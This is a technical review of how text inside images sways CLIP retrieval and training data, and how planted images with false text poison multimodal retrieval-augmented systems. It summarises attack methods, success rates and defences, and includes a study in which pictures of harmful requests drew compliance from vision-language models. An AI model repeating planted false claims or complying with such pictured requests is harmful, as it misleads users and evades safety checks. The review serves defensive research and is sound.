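The way the score works suggests limits on what a seller can gain by writing a word in a picture. The word mainly helps with queries close to it, and it can lower the picture's score for what the picture actually shows. Shoppers and moderators can also see the word. If many sellers write the same word, none of them gains much over the others, but users still get worse results. Engines that rank only by the picture's CLIP score are the most exposed, because the written word has less influence when the ranking also considers titles or past clicks.

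The closest experiment used optimised pixel patches rather than plain words. In *Towards Making a Trojan-Horse Attack on Text-to-Image Retrieval*, Hu, Chen and Li (2022) placed a QR code in the corner of each advertising image and adjusted the code's pixels to move CLIP's embedding of the whole image towards a chosen word, such as "cow". People could still scan the code but would not see the word in it.

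Hu and colleagues tested 24 words on Flickr30k, a standard set of captioned photographs, and counted how often at least one planted image appeared in the top ten results. With the original CLIP, at least one did for 97.2% of queries containing the chosen word. The share of queries with a relevant photograph in the top ten fell from 94.9% to 52.1%. With a version of CLIP that they had trained further on Flickr30k, planted images reached the top ten for 77.1% of queries, and 95.3% of queries still had a relevant photograph there.

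These results apply to an attacker who knows the model's exact weights. When Hu and colleagues prepared the patches on the original CLIP and tested them on the further-trained version, the rate was only 18.5% on Flickr30k and 7.8% on COCO, another set of photographs. The test collections were also small, at 1,000 and 5,000 photographs, so the attack competed with far fewer genuine matches than it would on a shopping site.

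Adding written words to a picture doesn't require access to a model's weights, so the method may transfer better between models. It is unknown how often such pictures would reach the top ten results in a large collection. The Trojan-horse study is good evidence that a few planted pictures can displace relevant ones, but it provides little evidence about whether ordinary lettering can do the same.

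### Newer embedding models

SigLIP 2, jina-clip and Qwen3-VL-Embedding are newer alternatives to OpenAI's CLIP for search. No one appears to have published how often any of them ranks a picture of the query word above a photograph of the thing it names.

The evidence is indirect. Westerhoff and colleagues found that SigLIP models resisted misleading notes better than CLIP models on average, but they tested how models choose labels. A model that usually picks "clock" over "taxi" for a clock with a "taxi" note on it could still rank a card reading "taxi" above real taxis in a search. Jenq and Shen's titles raised SigLIP 2's photograph-only results by 11 to 23 points, so written words have a strong effect on its image embeddings. Their queries were pictures, though, and typed text might give a different result.

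*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) measures how close together jina-clip-v2 and a Qwen3-VL-Embedding model place a text and a picture of that text, but it doesn't compare either with photographs. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) includes searches for document pages in its benchmarks. Reading text in images helps with those searches, so a model could get better at them while becoming more likely to return a picture of the word "cat" for the query "cat".

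*Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026), which tests how much of a picture's content survives in its embedding, provides some evidence against a strong response to text. The best scores were 62.7 for the content of natural images and 23.7 for text within scenes, both from Qwen3-VL-Embedding models. In one example, an embedding preserved the scene but lost the name and number on a sports shirt. A model could lose small details like these and still respond strongly to one large word, so the benchmark doesn't rule out the problem.

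It is also unclear how much the match depends on the word's meaning. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) notes that researchers have focused more on whether image encoders recognise characters than on whether they connect written words with visual concepts, and that two studies from 2022 reached different conclusions about CLIP.

### Separating visual relevance from word matching

A test could begin with four versions of a picture for each query:

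| | Has the word "cat" | Doesn't have the word |
|---|---|---|
| **Shows a cat** | A | B |
| **Doesn't show a cat** | C | D |

The most useful figure would be how often C outranks B, since a search for visible cats should almost never rank C higher. The score difference between A and B measures what the word adds to a picture that is already relevant, and the difference between C and D measures what it adds to one that isn't. Researchers could keep everything else the same by editing the word into a copy of the same photograph. They would also need versions with an unrelated word of the same length, because any writing covers part of the picture.

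Changing the word in the picture would help explain why it matches a search for "cat". A high score for a picture of the word "gat" would suggest that the model responds to spelling, while a high score for "feline" would suggest that it responds to meaning.

Earlier studies have tested the two kinds of information separately. Mafla and colleagues divided photographs by whether they share a word with a caption. *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (2026) examines searches that combine a reference picture with a written instruction, running each query with the picture alone, the text alone and both together. In one fashion search, the picture alone put the right item first, while the text alone put it 64,005th, so the query didn't really test the instruction. In another, the right item ranked 188th with the text alone, 3,724th with the picture alone and first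 with both.

How often users would notice the fault depends on how many pictures of words a collection contains, so a test with edited pictures can't measure it. A second test should use a real collection and ask people whether each of the top ten results shows the thing searched for and whether it contains the word. The share of results that contain the word without showing the thing would directly measure how much the fault affects search results.

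The test also needs queries where the user wants the words, such as a brand name or "a poster that says cat". It could run PicCollage's method at several values of $\lambda$ on both kinds of query. A good value would remove most of the unwanted pictures of words from the results for the first kind while still finding the posters for the second. If no single value did both, the engine would have to choose $\lambda$ separately for each query.

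## Can an image with false text mislead a system that answers from retrieved images?

An image with false text can mislead such a system if it retrieves the image for a user's question and the answering model repeats the false text. Small tests suggest that this happens. The larger and better-known experiments put the false claim somewhere other than visible words, so their success rates don't measure this risk.

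### The two conditions

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) passes search results to a model that writes an answer from them, whereas in ordinary image search a person looks at the results and can ignore a bad one. In multimodal RAG, the database holds pictures, often with text attached. *mRAG* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps: a retriever finds candidates, a re-ranker moves the most relevant ones to the front, and a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, writes the answer.

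Some of these systems handle questions that are better answered with a picture than with text, such as whether a certain hummingbird's beak is thicker than its eye is wide (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Vis-Poison*). Others search documents. *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that store each page of a PDF as a screenshot, which keeps charts and tables intact. These systems have to read the text in the screenshots to be useful.

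Someone who plants a false picture in the database has to meet two conditions, which Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The retriever must select the picture for the target question, and the answering model must then believe it, which here just means that the answer repeats the false claim. The chance of success is the product of two probabilities:

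$$P(\text{false answer}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{believed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The attack succeeds only if the retriever selects the picture and the model then bases its answer on the false text. If the retriever selects the picture for 60% of the target questions, and the model uses the false text in half of those cases, the attack succeeds for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 30%, of the questions.

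When a system retrieves five pictures instead of one, a planted picture is more likely to be among them, but it may have less effect on the answer because the other four may contradict it.

### Why visible words can meet both

Text in an image can raise the image's retrieval score for a question and also supply a false answer. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and a planted image shows the bridge's name with the wrong year. The name helps the retriever match the image to the question, and the year provides the false answer.

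There is good evidence that false text in images can mislead models. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) added a wrong answer option to the frames of a video and then asked a multiple-choice question about it. On one benchmark, this lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, by 41.8 points, even though the correct answer was visible in the video. When an image is planted in a RAG database, the model may have no contrary evidence. On the other hand, the added text repeated one of the listed options word for word, which probably made it easier to follow than a false statement would be in an open question. Model size may also matter, since Westerhoff and colleagues found that vision-language models with larger language models were less vulnerable to misleading text.

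Shereen and colleagues come closest to testing both conditions with visible words. They asked two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, to make an image that a document system would retrieve for one chosen question and that would lead to a chosen false answer. This attack needs no access to the system. The database held 1,000 genuine pages, and the table shows how often the planted image came first:

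| Retriever | Images made by Gemini | Images made by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 40% |
| ColPali (built for document pages) | 60% | 20% |
| GME (trained partly on document pages) | 100% | 40% |

GPT-5's images did worse here but were more convincing than Gemini's. Shereen and colleagues gave each image directly to three small answering models and measured how similar the answer was to the planned false one, with 1 meaning identical wording. In the runs that used CLIP as the retriever, GPT-5's images averaged between 0.64 and 0.87, and Gemini's between 0.41 and 0.53. Attacks that had no effect scored about 0.46, because true and false answers to the same question are already similar. Gemini's images therefore met the first condition but mostly failed the second.

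Shereen and colleagues attribute this partial success to the readable text in the images. That is plausible, but they don't compare these images with versions without the text. Each average also covers only five runs on a single question, so "40%" means two runs.

A planted image seems to work only for questions close to its text. An image aimed at two unrelated questions, with a false answer for each, ranked first 48% of the time on average. An image aimed at every possible question never ranked first. Surprisingly, images aimed at five related questions ranked first only 1% of the time, but the planned answer in that test was a fixed refusal to reply. The refusal shares no words with the topic, so this result is weak evidence about false statements that do.

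### Retrieval by caption and retrieval by embedding

Many systems search captions instead of picture embeddings. A vision-language model writes a caption for each picture when it enters the database, and the retriever compares the question with that caption. Words in the picture then affect retrieval only if the caption includes them. The caption will probably include a large headline, but it may omit a number on a small sign.

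But the answering model usually receives the picture itself, and it can read the small sign even if the caption left it out. Liang and colleagues use a photograph of a rooster to show how a caption can miss such a detail. Their model attended to the whole bird when asked for a caption, but to the feet when asked how many toes a rooster has. A caption can therefore be accurate and get the picture retrieved for good reasons, yet omit the false detail that decides the answer.

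Captions give a filter some text to check before the picture reaches the answering model, but they weaken retrieval, at least for searches that start from a picture. Hu and colleagues found that matching pictures with pictures put the right article first for 57.7% of queries on InfoSeek, a set of questions about photographs. Matching the same pictures with generated captions did so for 31.1%.

A third design adds weighted scores for the picture and its stored text, so words visible in the picture directly affect only the picture score. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, attacked such a system by changing the captions and other stored text but not the pictures, and report success rates of up to 91%. Their result therefore doesn't measure the effect of text inside images.

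### *Poisoned-MRAG* and *Vis-Poison*

Two of the most detailed studies of planted pictures also mostly leave out visible words. Liu and colleagues put the false claim in the text that accompanies a picture. The picture is either a copy of the one in the user's question or a generated picture with a pixel perturbation, tiny changes that people hardly notice but that move the picture's embedding. Liang and colleagues put the false claim in the picture's visual content, for example by changing an object's colour, and do not control any accompanying text.

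| | *Poisoned-MRAG* | *Vis-Poison* |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the poison | Accompanying text, in one version with a pixel perturbation | Altered picture |
| What the attacker knows | The target question; also the retriever in the pixel version | The target question |
| Retriever | A CLIP model fine-tuned for multimodal search | Captions, or embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP or Qwen3-VL-Embedding |
| Database size | 481,782 and 335,135 picture-text pairs | 1,000 to 30,000 pictures |
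| Items inserted per question | 5 | 1 |
| Items given to the answering model | 3 | 1 |
| Retrieval success | 95–100% | 57–88% with 30,000 pictures |
| False answers | 86–98%, averaged over eight models | 40–65% with 30,000 pictures |

The number of inserted items explains part of the gap between the last two rows. Liu and colleagues' attack planted five pairs, enough to fill all three retrieved results, so the answering model often received no genuine evidence. The attacker also knew the target question in advance, including its picture. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that most attacks on multimodal RAG assume access to future questions, which a real attacker would often have to guess.

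*Vis-Poison* can be used to check the two-condition model because it reports a separate rate for each condition. With 30,000 pictures from the COCO photograph collection, CLIP retrieved the altered picture for 66.75% of the questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the altered picture directly, it gave the intended false answer in 69.5% of cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 46.4%, which is close to 46.35%, the lowest end-to-end rate that Liang and colleagues measured for Claude with embedding-based retrieval on this collection.

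Even on questions that the six answering models could answer correctly without any picture, an altered picture led them to the false answer 62.4% of the time on average.

Two features of the experiment probably make the rates higher than they would be in practice. The databases consisted of everyday photographs, so for a question about a rare hummingbird, few other images were likely to rank first. The rates also exclude the 27% of attempts in which the editing software failed to produce a convincing picture, although an attacker could try again.

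A small part of *Vis-Poison* may involve false text. Its editing instructions allowed changes to text already in the scene, such as signs and labels, but no added overlays. For "sign" edits, one of nine types, the models' answers followed the altered pictures 78.6% of the time, compared with 69.8% for all types. If most of these edits changed lettering, this suggests that models are easily misled by false text that looks like part of the scene. It doesn't show that the text helped with retrieval, because the attack relied on keeping the rest of the picture similar to the original.

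### Does embedding distance predict success?

*Reading Between the Pixels*, a study from April 2026, tested whether a picture of a text misleads a model more when its embedding is close to that of the text. Researchers at Cisco turned 1,000 harmful requests into pictures of black text on white, at twelve font sizes, and sent them to four vision-language models. Success meant that the model complied at least in part. They measured the straight-line distance $d$ between the picture's embedding and the text's, which is another way to express the CLIP score $s$:

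$$d^2 = 2 - 2s$$

With JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels. These distances correspond to scores of about 0.20 and 0.41.

Attacks tended to succeed more often when the distance was shorter. The correlation between distance and success ranged from −0.71 to −0.80 for JinaCLIP and from −0.81 to −0.93 for Qwen3-VL-Embedding. In a second test, the researchers blurred, rotated or otherwise changed the pictures. Seven of the eight correlations in that test were statistically significant, and the eighth was just short of significance (p = 0.052).

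Each of these correlations compares twelve averages, one per font size, so it doesn't show that distance predicts which individual pictures will succeed. Most of the correlation also comes from text too small to read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 1.2% of the requests at 6 pixels and 21.6% at 10 pixels. From 10 to 28 pixels, the JinaCLIP distance kept shrinking, but Claude's compliance fell to 18.0%. Across the ten sizes from 10 pixels up, the published averages give a correlation of about +0.8 for Claude, the opposite of the overall pattern, and close to zero for Mistral-Large-3. Distance may therefore mostly indicate whether the text is legible.

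The study involved no retrieval, and following a harmful instruction is different from repeating a false claim. Legibility should still affect both whether a RAG system retrieves a picture and whether the picture misleads the model. Suppose half of the planted pictures are easy to read, with a 0.9 chance of being retrieved and a 0.8 chance of misleading the model once retrieved. For the other half, which are hard to read, the chances are 0.3 and 0.2. The averages are 0.6 and 0.5, as in the first example, but the attack now succeeds 39% of the time instead of 30%, because the pictures most likely to be retrieved are also the most likely to mislead the model. A test that averages the chance of misleading the model over all planted pictures, including those the retriever would never select, can therefore underestimate the risk.

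### Defences

Liang and colleagues checked the caption of each altered picture for malicious instructions, then fact-checked it against the web. Together these checks blocked 22.8% of the pictures, while image-forgery detection software blocked 3.9%. The text check frequently blocked *MM-PoisonRAG* (2025), an attack that states its false claims in text. False words in a picture might be about as easy to catch as those claims if the caption repeats them, but as hard to catch as an altered picture if it doesn't.

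Shereen and colleagues had three vision-language models judge whether the retrieved picture suited the question and whether the answer followed from the picture. Two of the three judges gave the attacks scores near zero. Attackers who knew the judge and optimised their pixels against it raised its scores to between 0.79 and 1. A plain page with a false statement might pass without this optimisation, because the page is relevant, the answer follows from it, and neither check tests whether the page is true.

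Checking who supplied a picture would avoid this problem, but Liu, Shereen and Liang and their respective colleagues did not include it among the defences they tested, so its benefit is unmeasured.

**Comparing several pictures.** The models answered from *Vis-Poison*'s altered pictures 70.6% of the time when given one picture, and still 63.1% of the time when given three. The extra pictures came from the same collection of everyday photographs and were often unrelated to the question, so they were unlikely to contradict the false one. A database with several good sources on each subject might reduce the error more.

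Planting extra pictures helps an attacker less if they are identical, because duplicates can be removed. When Liu and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the larger database, the success rate of the attack that reused the user's picture fell from 98% to 54%. Planted pairs then filled a third of the retrieved places, as expected if the one remaining pair was still retrieved every time, alongside two genuine ones. The pixel version was unaffected because no two of its pictures were identical. An attacker who writes the same false sentence on five different photographs would also escape this check.

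Liu and colleagues also tested a defence that searches by picture and by text separately, then merges the results. In a test with 20 questions, it lowered the success rate of one version of the attack from 100% to 85% and of the other from 95% to 65%, but it lowered the system's accuracy without an attack from 95% to 60%. Another defence, which removes pixel perturbations from every picture, would probably leave legible words in place.

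*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) describes a defence in which a second model transcribes the text in a picture and removes any injected instructions. The answering model then receives the picture and the cleaned transcript, with a warning to ignore instructions that appear only in the picture. This defence is better suited to stopping commands than false facts. A filter that looks for commands is not designed to remove, for example, a wrong opening year for a bridge. To catch that error, the system would have to compare the transcript with other sources and have a rule for which source to trust.

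Making the image encoder ignore words would only make it harder for false text to get an image retrieved. The answering model could still read false text in an image retrieved for other reasons. A system that searches document pages would also lose most of the information it needs to find them.

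## Why does CLIP-score filtering keep pictures of captions?

Words in an image that repeat its caption raise the pair's CLIP score, so a book cover captioned with its title can pass a CLIP-score filter more easily than a good photograph with a vague caption. In LAION-2B, the best-studied dataset filtered by CLIP score, more than half of the images contain text. It is harder to tell how much of this is due to the filter and how much to text being common in web images.

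### From web pages to training pairs

LAION, an organisation that publishes open datasets, builds its image-text datasets from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its software searches the archived pages for images with *alt-text*, a description that browsers show when an image can't load and screen readers read aloud to blind users. It uses the alt-text as the image's caption. The software then downloads the images, discards pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data, and removes duplicates. Finally, it computes each pair's CLIP score and drops pairs that score below a cut-off.

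*LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) set the CLIP-score cut-off at 0.3. For a much larger dataset, *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) lowered it to 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for all others. Filtering at these cut-offs removed about 90% of 50 billion candidate pairs. The English pairs that remained make up LAION-2B.

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for comparing ways of choosing training data. Gadre and colleagues found about 88 billion possible image-text pairs in Common Crawl, tried to download 40 billion and got 16.8 billion. They removed unsafe content and near-copies of test images, then took a random 12.8 billion pairs as a shared pool called CommonPool, from which participants choose pairs to train on. One simple method is to keep the pairs with the highest CLIP scores. When Gadre and colleagues filtered by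 score alone, keeping roughly the top 30% produced the best models.

DataComp-1B contains the pairs that pass both this CLIP-score filter and a second filter that keeps images similar to those in ImageNet. The second filter may remove some pages of text, although ImageNet has categories for book jackets, comic books and menus.

| Dataset | Rule | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | Score of at least 0.3 | 413 million |
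| LAION-5B, English captions (LAION-2B) | Score of at least 0.28 | 2.32 billion |
| LAION-5B, all other captions | Score of at least 0.26 | 3.53 billion |
| CommonPool, top 30% | Score of at least 0.243, from a larger CLIP model | 3.8 billion |
| DataComp-1B | The same top 30%, plus similarity to ImageNet images | 1.4 billion |

A cut-off means little unless we know which model produced the scores. LAION-5B's creators used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 for English captions, while DataComp's filter uses the larger ViT-L/14. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports that the top 30% of CommonPool begins at 0.243 with the larger model and 0.281 with the smaller one. An image-caption pair that scores 0.27 would therefore pass with the larger model and fail with the smaller one.

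Later papers don't always report LAION's cut-offs correctly. *T-MARS* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.281 for LAION-400M, which is the CommonPool figure for ViT-B/32. Hong and colleagues give the right number but write that LAION's developers chose it to improve the models trained on the data. The LAION-400M paper mentions only human inspection as the method for choosing it. The method matters because a person who checks whether a book cover matches its title will say that it does.

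### A photograph and a book cover at 0.28

Suppose a filter drops image-caption pairs that score below 0.28 (the scores here are invented). A photograph of a fishing boat in a harbour has the alt-text "our last morning in Cornwall". The caption describes little that is visible, so the pair scores 0.27 and the filter drops it. A book cover has a small drawing of a boat and the title "The Harbour Master" in large letters, and its alt-text is the same title. The drawing alone would score 0.24 with this caption, but the printed title raises the score to 0.30, so the filter keeps the cover. A model trained on the filtered data is therefore trained on the cover but not the photograph, even though the photograph matched its caption better than the drawing did.

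Small advantages like this can change the make-up of a whole dataset if the filter drops most of the candidates. Suppose that 20% of the candidate pairs have captions that repeat words from the image. The scores of the other pairs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.06, and the repeated words add 0.03 on average. The next table shows the effect of three different cut-offs:

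| Other pairs that pass | Pairs with repeated words that pass | Share of the filtered dataset with repeated words |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85% | 23% |
| 30% | 49% | 29% |
| 10% | 22% | 35% |

Pairs with repeated words make up 20% of the candidates, 23% of the dataset after the loosest filter, and 35% after the strictest. The strictest filter raises their share most because few pairs reach its high cut-off, and an extra 0.03 in CLIP score more than doubles a pair's chance of reaching it. LAION-5B's filter, which dropped about 90% of its candidates, is closest to the last row.

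### The text in LAION-2B

In 2023, Lin and colleagues ran text-recognition software on 1.985 billion LAION-2B images and compared the words it found with the captions. They found text in 54.6% of the images. About 15.4% of all caption words appeared in the image with exactly the same spelling, and 30.5% did under fuzzy matching, which also accepts words that differ by a few letters. Fuzzy matching allows for letters the software misread, but it can treat two different short words as the same.

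The count has errors in both directions. The software misses some matches because it does poorly on images with more than 100 words, which make up about 2% of the dataset. But the published matching procedure counts any shared word, so a caption that shares only the word "the" with the text in its image would count as a parrot caption.

The paper's table lists 663.6 million images that share at least one word with their caption, which is about 61% of the 1,083.9 million images that contain text and 33% of all the images. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which states that over 90% of captions share at least one word with their image.

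Lin and colleagues grouped the images by visual similarity, and every group contained some images with text. In the groups with the most text, the highest-scoring images included book covers, posters, advertisements, screenshots of TV shows and presentation slides. Words that were larger in the image were more likely to appear in its caption.

Counting shared words doesn't show whether the rest of the picture also matches the caption. Maini and colleagues, who propose a filter that covers up text before scoring, judged this by hand in a pilot study of 500 LAION pairs:

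| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7% |
| The visual content, in an image without text | 46.7% |
| The visual content, in an image with unrelated text | 9.8% |
| Both the visual content and the text | 19.1% |
| Only the text | 20.7% |

In about a fifth of the pairs, only the text connected the image to its caption. With 500 pairs, sampling error alone could move that figure by about 3.5 percentage points either way. The percentages can't all be exact, since 3.7% of 500 would be 18.5 pairs.

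The two studies roughly agree on how common text is, finding it in 49.6% of the images in Maini and colleagues' pilot study and 54.6% in Lin and colleagues' full profile. They differ more on how often the text matches the caption. Among images with text, Maini and colleagues judged that 80% matched, while Lin and colleagues' exact count was 61%. Some difference is expected, because a person can recognise a match even when the software misreads the text or the wording differs slightly.

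### What happens when the words are removed

Lin and colleagues painted over the text in LAION-2B images and scored the results with ViT-B/32, the model used to filter the dataset. In a separate test, they covered only the words that also appeared in the caption.

| Images | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| With text, unaltered | 0.3358 |
| With text, random areas covered | 0.3260 |
| With text, all text covered | 0.2974 |
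| With text, only the words shared with the caption covered | 0.2993 |
| Without text, unaltered | 0.3223 |

Covering all the text lowered the CLIP score by 0.0286 more than covering random areas did, which is an estimate of how much the words themselves contributed. Covering only the words shared with the caption lowered the score almost as much as covering all the text, so most of the effect comes from matching words.

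With their text covered, these images also scored lower than images that never had any text (0.2974 compared with 0.3223). Damage from painting over the text probably explains only about 0.01 of that gap. We would expect the remainder if the filter accepts weaker visual matches when the caption matches the text in the image. But it could also arise without a filter, if captions that repeat the text tend to say less about the rest of the image.

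The mean score with all text covered was still above the cut-off of 0.28, so these averages don't show that most of the images needed their text to pass, though some clearly did. For a later experiment, Lin and colleagues selected three million pairs whose scores fell by at least 0.1 when they covered the text. These pairs originally averaged 0.351, so without text they averaged at most 0.251. Another set of three million lost at least 0.3, so their average fell from 0.376 to 0.076 or less. Lin and colleagues don't report how many such pairs the whole dataset contains.

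These sets also suggest that a stricter cut-off would make the problem worse, because pairs that depended more on their text tended to have higher original scores. Pairs whose scores rose when the text was removed had an average original score of only 0.319.

The removal test used images from LAION-2B, which had all already passed the filter. Pairs whose in-image text added a lot to the score were more likely to pass, so 0.0286 is probably higher than the average for unfiltered web pairs.

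Mirroring an image is another way to check for this effect, because it makes most words hard to read but leaves most objects recognisable. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) shows image-text pairs that have extremely high CLIP scores but score low when the image is mirrored. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such pairs are.

### Is the filter or the web responsible?

Parrot captions would exist even without a CLIP filter. If a banner on a shop's website reads "Summer sale", the most useful alt-text is "Summer sale", because a blind visitor needs to know what the banner says.

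OpenAI's original training data is further evidence that the web supplies pairs whose captions repeat the text in the image. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI searched for pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries and included up to 20,000 pairs per query. OpenAI had no finished CLIP model to filter this data with, yet CLIP learned to read from it, so the data presumably contained many such pairs.

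Lin and colleagues profiled two other datasets in the same way to see whether CLIP filtering makes images that contain their captions more common than they already are on the web. CC12M contains web images and captions that its creators selected with fixed rules instead of CLIP. MMC4 contains web documents with images, and its creators used CLIP to match each image to a piece of the text.

| | LAION-2B | CC12M | MMC4 |
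|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 1,985 million | 9.2 million | 527 million |
| Images with text | 54.6% | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Caption words in the image, exact | 15.4% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| The same, in images with text only | 28.2% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Caption words in the image, fuzzy | 30.5% | 15.9% | 15.7% |

The published tables for CC12M and MMC4 seem to have two rows swapped, and the figures here reverse the swap. In CC12M, for example, 37.1% of the images contain text, so an overall exact rate of 6.2% implies a rate of about 16.8% among those images. But the published table lists 16.75% as the overall fuzzy rate.

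LAION-2B's exact rate is about two and a half times CC12M's, partly because more of its images contain text and partly because its captions repeat more of that text. A CLIP filter would produce differences in the same direction. But CC12M's creators also used a relaxed version of the rules for a smaller, more heavily cleaned dataset, and the remaining rules may have removed many images with text or captions that repeat it. The comparison is therefore evidence that the CLIP filter contributes to the gap, but it can't show by how much.

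The exact rate can be misleading on its own. MMC4's creators used CLIP, yet MMC4 has a lower rate than CC12M. Lin and colleagues attribute this to MMC4's longer texts, since a few matching words make up a smaller share of a long text than of a short caption.

A newer dataset, MetaCLIP, suggests that training sets contain so many images with text mainly because the web does. It uses a reconstruction of OpenAI's query-based method and doesn't rely on CLIP scores to choose pairs. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found text in 50.3% of two billion MetaCLIP images, only about four points less than in LAION-2B. Charts and documents made up just 1.3%. The two studies used different methods to detect text, so even the four-point difference may not be real.

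LAION's filter may still favour images whose captions repeat the text in them and drop images with irrelevant text, even if it keeps about the usual share of images with text overall. To test this, researchers would need to know how often MetaCLIP's captions repeat the text in their images, but Fan and colleagues' figures cover only the images.

*Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) seems to contradict all these figures. It sorts 39 million images from Re-LAION, a cleaned version of LAION-5B, into ten groups by a text score between 0 and 1. About 92% of the images fall in the lowest group, and only 4,017 are in the top four. But the lowest group has an average score of 0.01, so it may include images with a small amount of text. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, counted an image if their software recognised any text.

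The most direct test would be to run the same text-recognition software on one pool of pairs before and after filtering. CommonPool suits this test because it contains both the pairs that pass the filter and those that don't.

### What else the filter selects

Hong and colleagues made this kind of before-and-after comparison in 2024 for languages, websites and groups of people rather than in-image text. They applied the top-30% filter to the smallest version of CommonPool, which has 12.8 million pairs, and recorded what share of each kind of pair passed.

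About 48% of pairs with English captions passed the filter, compared with 30% of all pairs. English captions made up 35.5% of the pool, so they would make up about 57% of the filtered data. Pairs from Western countries passed more often than pairs from elsewhere, and pairs whose captions used words such as "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than pairs whose captions mentioned other identities. In a sample of images with a single face, software labelled 42% more faces as male than as female before filtering, and 64% more afterwards.

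Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next category. Many of the individual sites with the highest pass rates sold photographs or other products. One was Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell classroom materials and the images are often worksheets.

Worksheets are full of text, and some of the stock photos had watermarks, but the audit can't show whether text helped these images pass. The stock photos may have passed because stock-photo sites write more accurate captions, since their customers find pictures by searching for words.

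Hong and colleagues suggest more broadly that the filter may favour pairs similar to CLIP's own training data, but they can't confirm this because OpenAI hasn't released that data. If they are right, captions that repeat the text in an image would be one of several patterns that CLIP learned from its training data and passed on through the filter. Schuhmann and colleagues similarly warned when they released LAION-5B that a dataset filtered with CLIP takes on the model's flaws and biases.

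The audit covers CommonPool, not LAION, but its findings may well apply to both. When Gadre and colleagues applied LAION-2B's filtering rule to CommonPool, models trained on the resulting data performed about as well as models trained on LAION-2B. This is only indirect evidence, because two datasets can produce equally accurate models and still contain different amounts of text in their images.

Researchers still filter by CLIP score. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) describes a new selection method that starts by keeping the top 70% of pairs. In the invented example above, a filter that loose raised the share of pairs with repeated words by only three points. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) uses DataComp's top-30% filter as the baseline for judging a filter written by an AI agent. The same paper reports that only 8.77 million of the 12.8 million pairs in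 the smallest version of CommonPool were still available, because DataComp distributes web addresses instead of images and many of the links no longer work. This is a problem for anyone who wants to run the missing test on CommonPool.

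## What does training on text-dominated images do to a model?

A CLIP model trained only on images with text is much worse at recognising objects than one trained on ordinary web images. Most of this loss in accuracy seems to come from image-caption pairs where the caption matches the words in the image and little else in it. The same images make models better at tasks that require reading.

### Training with and without text

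Lin and colleagues took subsets of equal size from LAION-2B and trained a new CLIP model on each one with the same settings. One subset was a random sample, so a little over half of its images probably contained text. Another had only images in which text-recognition software found no text, and a third had only images in which it found some. The tests were the 38 classification and retrieval tasks of the DataComp benchmark, with no further training. These are the results with 12 million pairs, for a ViT-B image encoder and an older design, ResNet-50:

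| Training images | ImageNet, ViT-B | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Average of 38 tasks, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without text | 37.0% | 40.9% | 36.4% |
| Random sample | 31.4% | 36.0% | 35.1% |
| With text only | 12.9% | 12.9% | 22.5% |

Leaving out images with text raised the ViT-B model's ImageNet accuracy by 5.6 points over the random sample, but raised its average over all 38 tasks by only 1.3 points. Being able to read helps with some of those tasks. For example, models that responded more strongly to text did better on MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits.

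Because the subsets are the same size, the runs measure the effect of replacing text-free images with images that contain text, not the effect of adding such images to a dataset. The random sample of 12 million contains about 5.4 million text-free images. ViT-B models trained on text-free sets of 3 million and 12 million images reached accuracies of 16.2% and 37.0%, so if accuracy grows with the logarithm of dataset size, training on 5.4 million would give about 25%. The random sample gave 31.4%, which suggests that adding the images with text helped a little overall. This estimate is rough, since the larger runs also used larger batches and probably more training steps.

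### Does the harm come from the text or from repeating it?

In another set of runs, Lin and colleagues trained models only on images with text and varied how much of the caption appeared in the image. They measured this as the share of caption words that the text-recognition software also found there. The table gives the ViT-B model's accuracy on ImageNet. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

| Caption words that appear in the image | 3 million pairs | 12 million pairs |
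|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 30.2% |
| At least 30% | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| At least 50% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| At least 80% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| All | 1.3% | 2.1% |

When every image contained text but the captions shared no words with it, accuracy was close to that of the random sample. With 12 million pairs, this set scored 6.8 points below the text-free set. A set in which at least 30% of the caption words appeared in the image scored another 24.3 points lower. Captions that repeat the text in the image are therefore associated with a much larger loss of accuracy than text in the image alone.

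It is less clear that repetition itself is the cause. A caption that describes its picture poorly can still pass LAION-2B's CLIP-score filter if it repeats words shown in the image, so the subsets probably differ in how well the captions describe the pictures. They may also differ in caption length, since Lin and colleagues suggest that captions get shorter as the share of repeated words rises.

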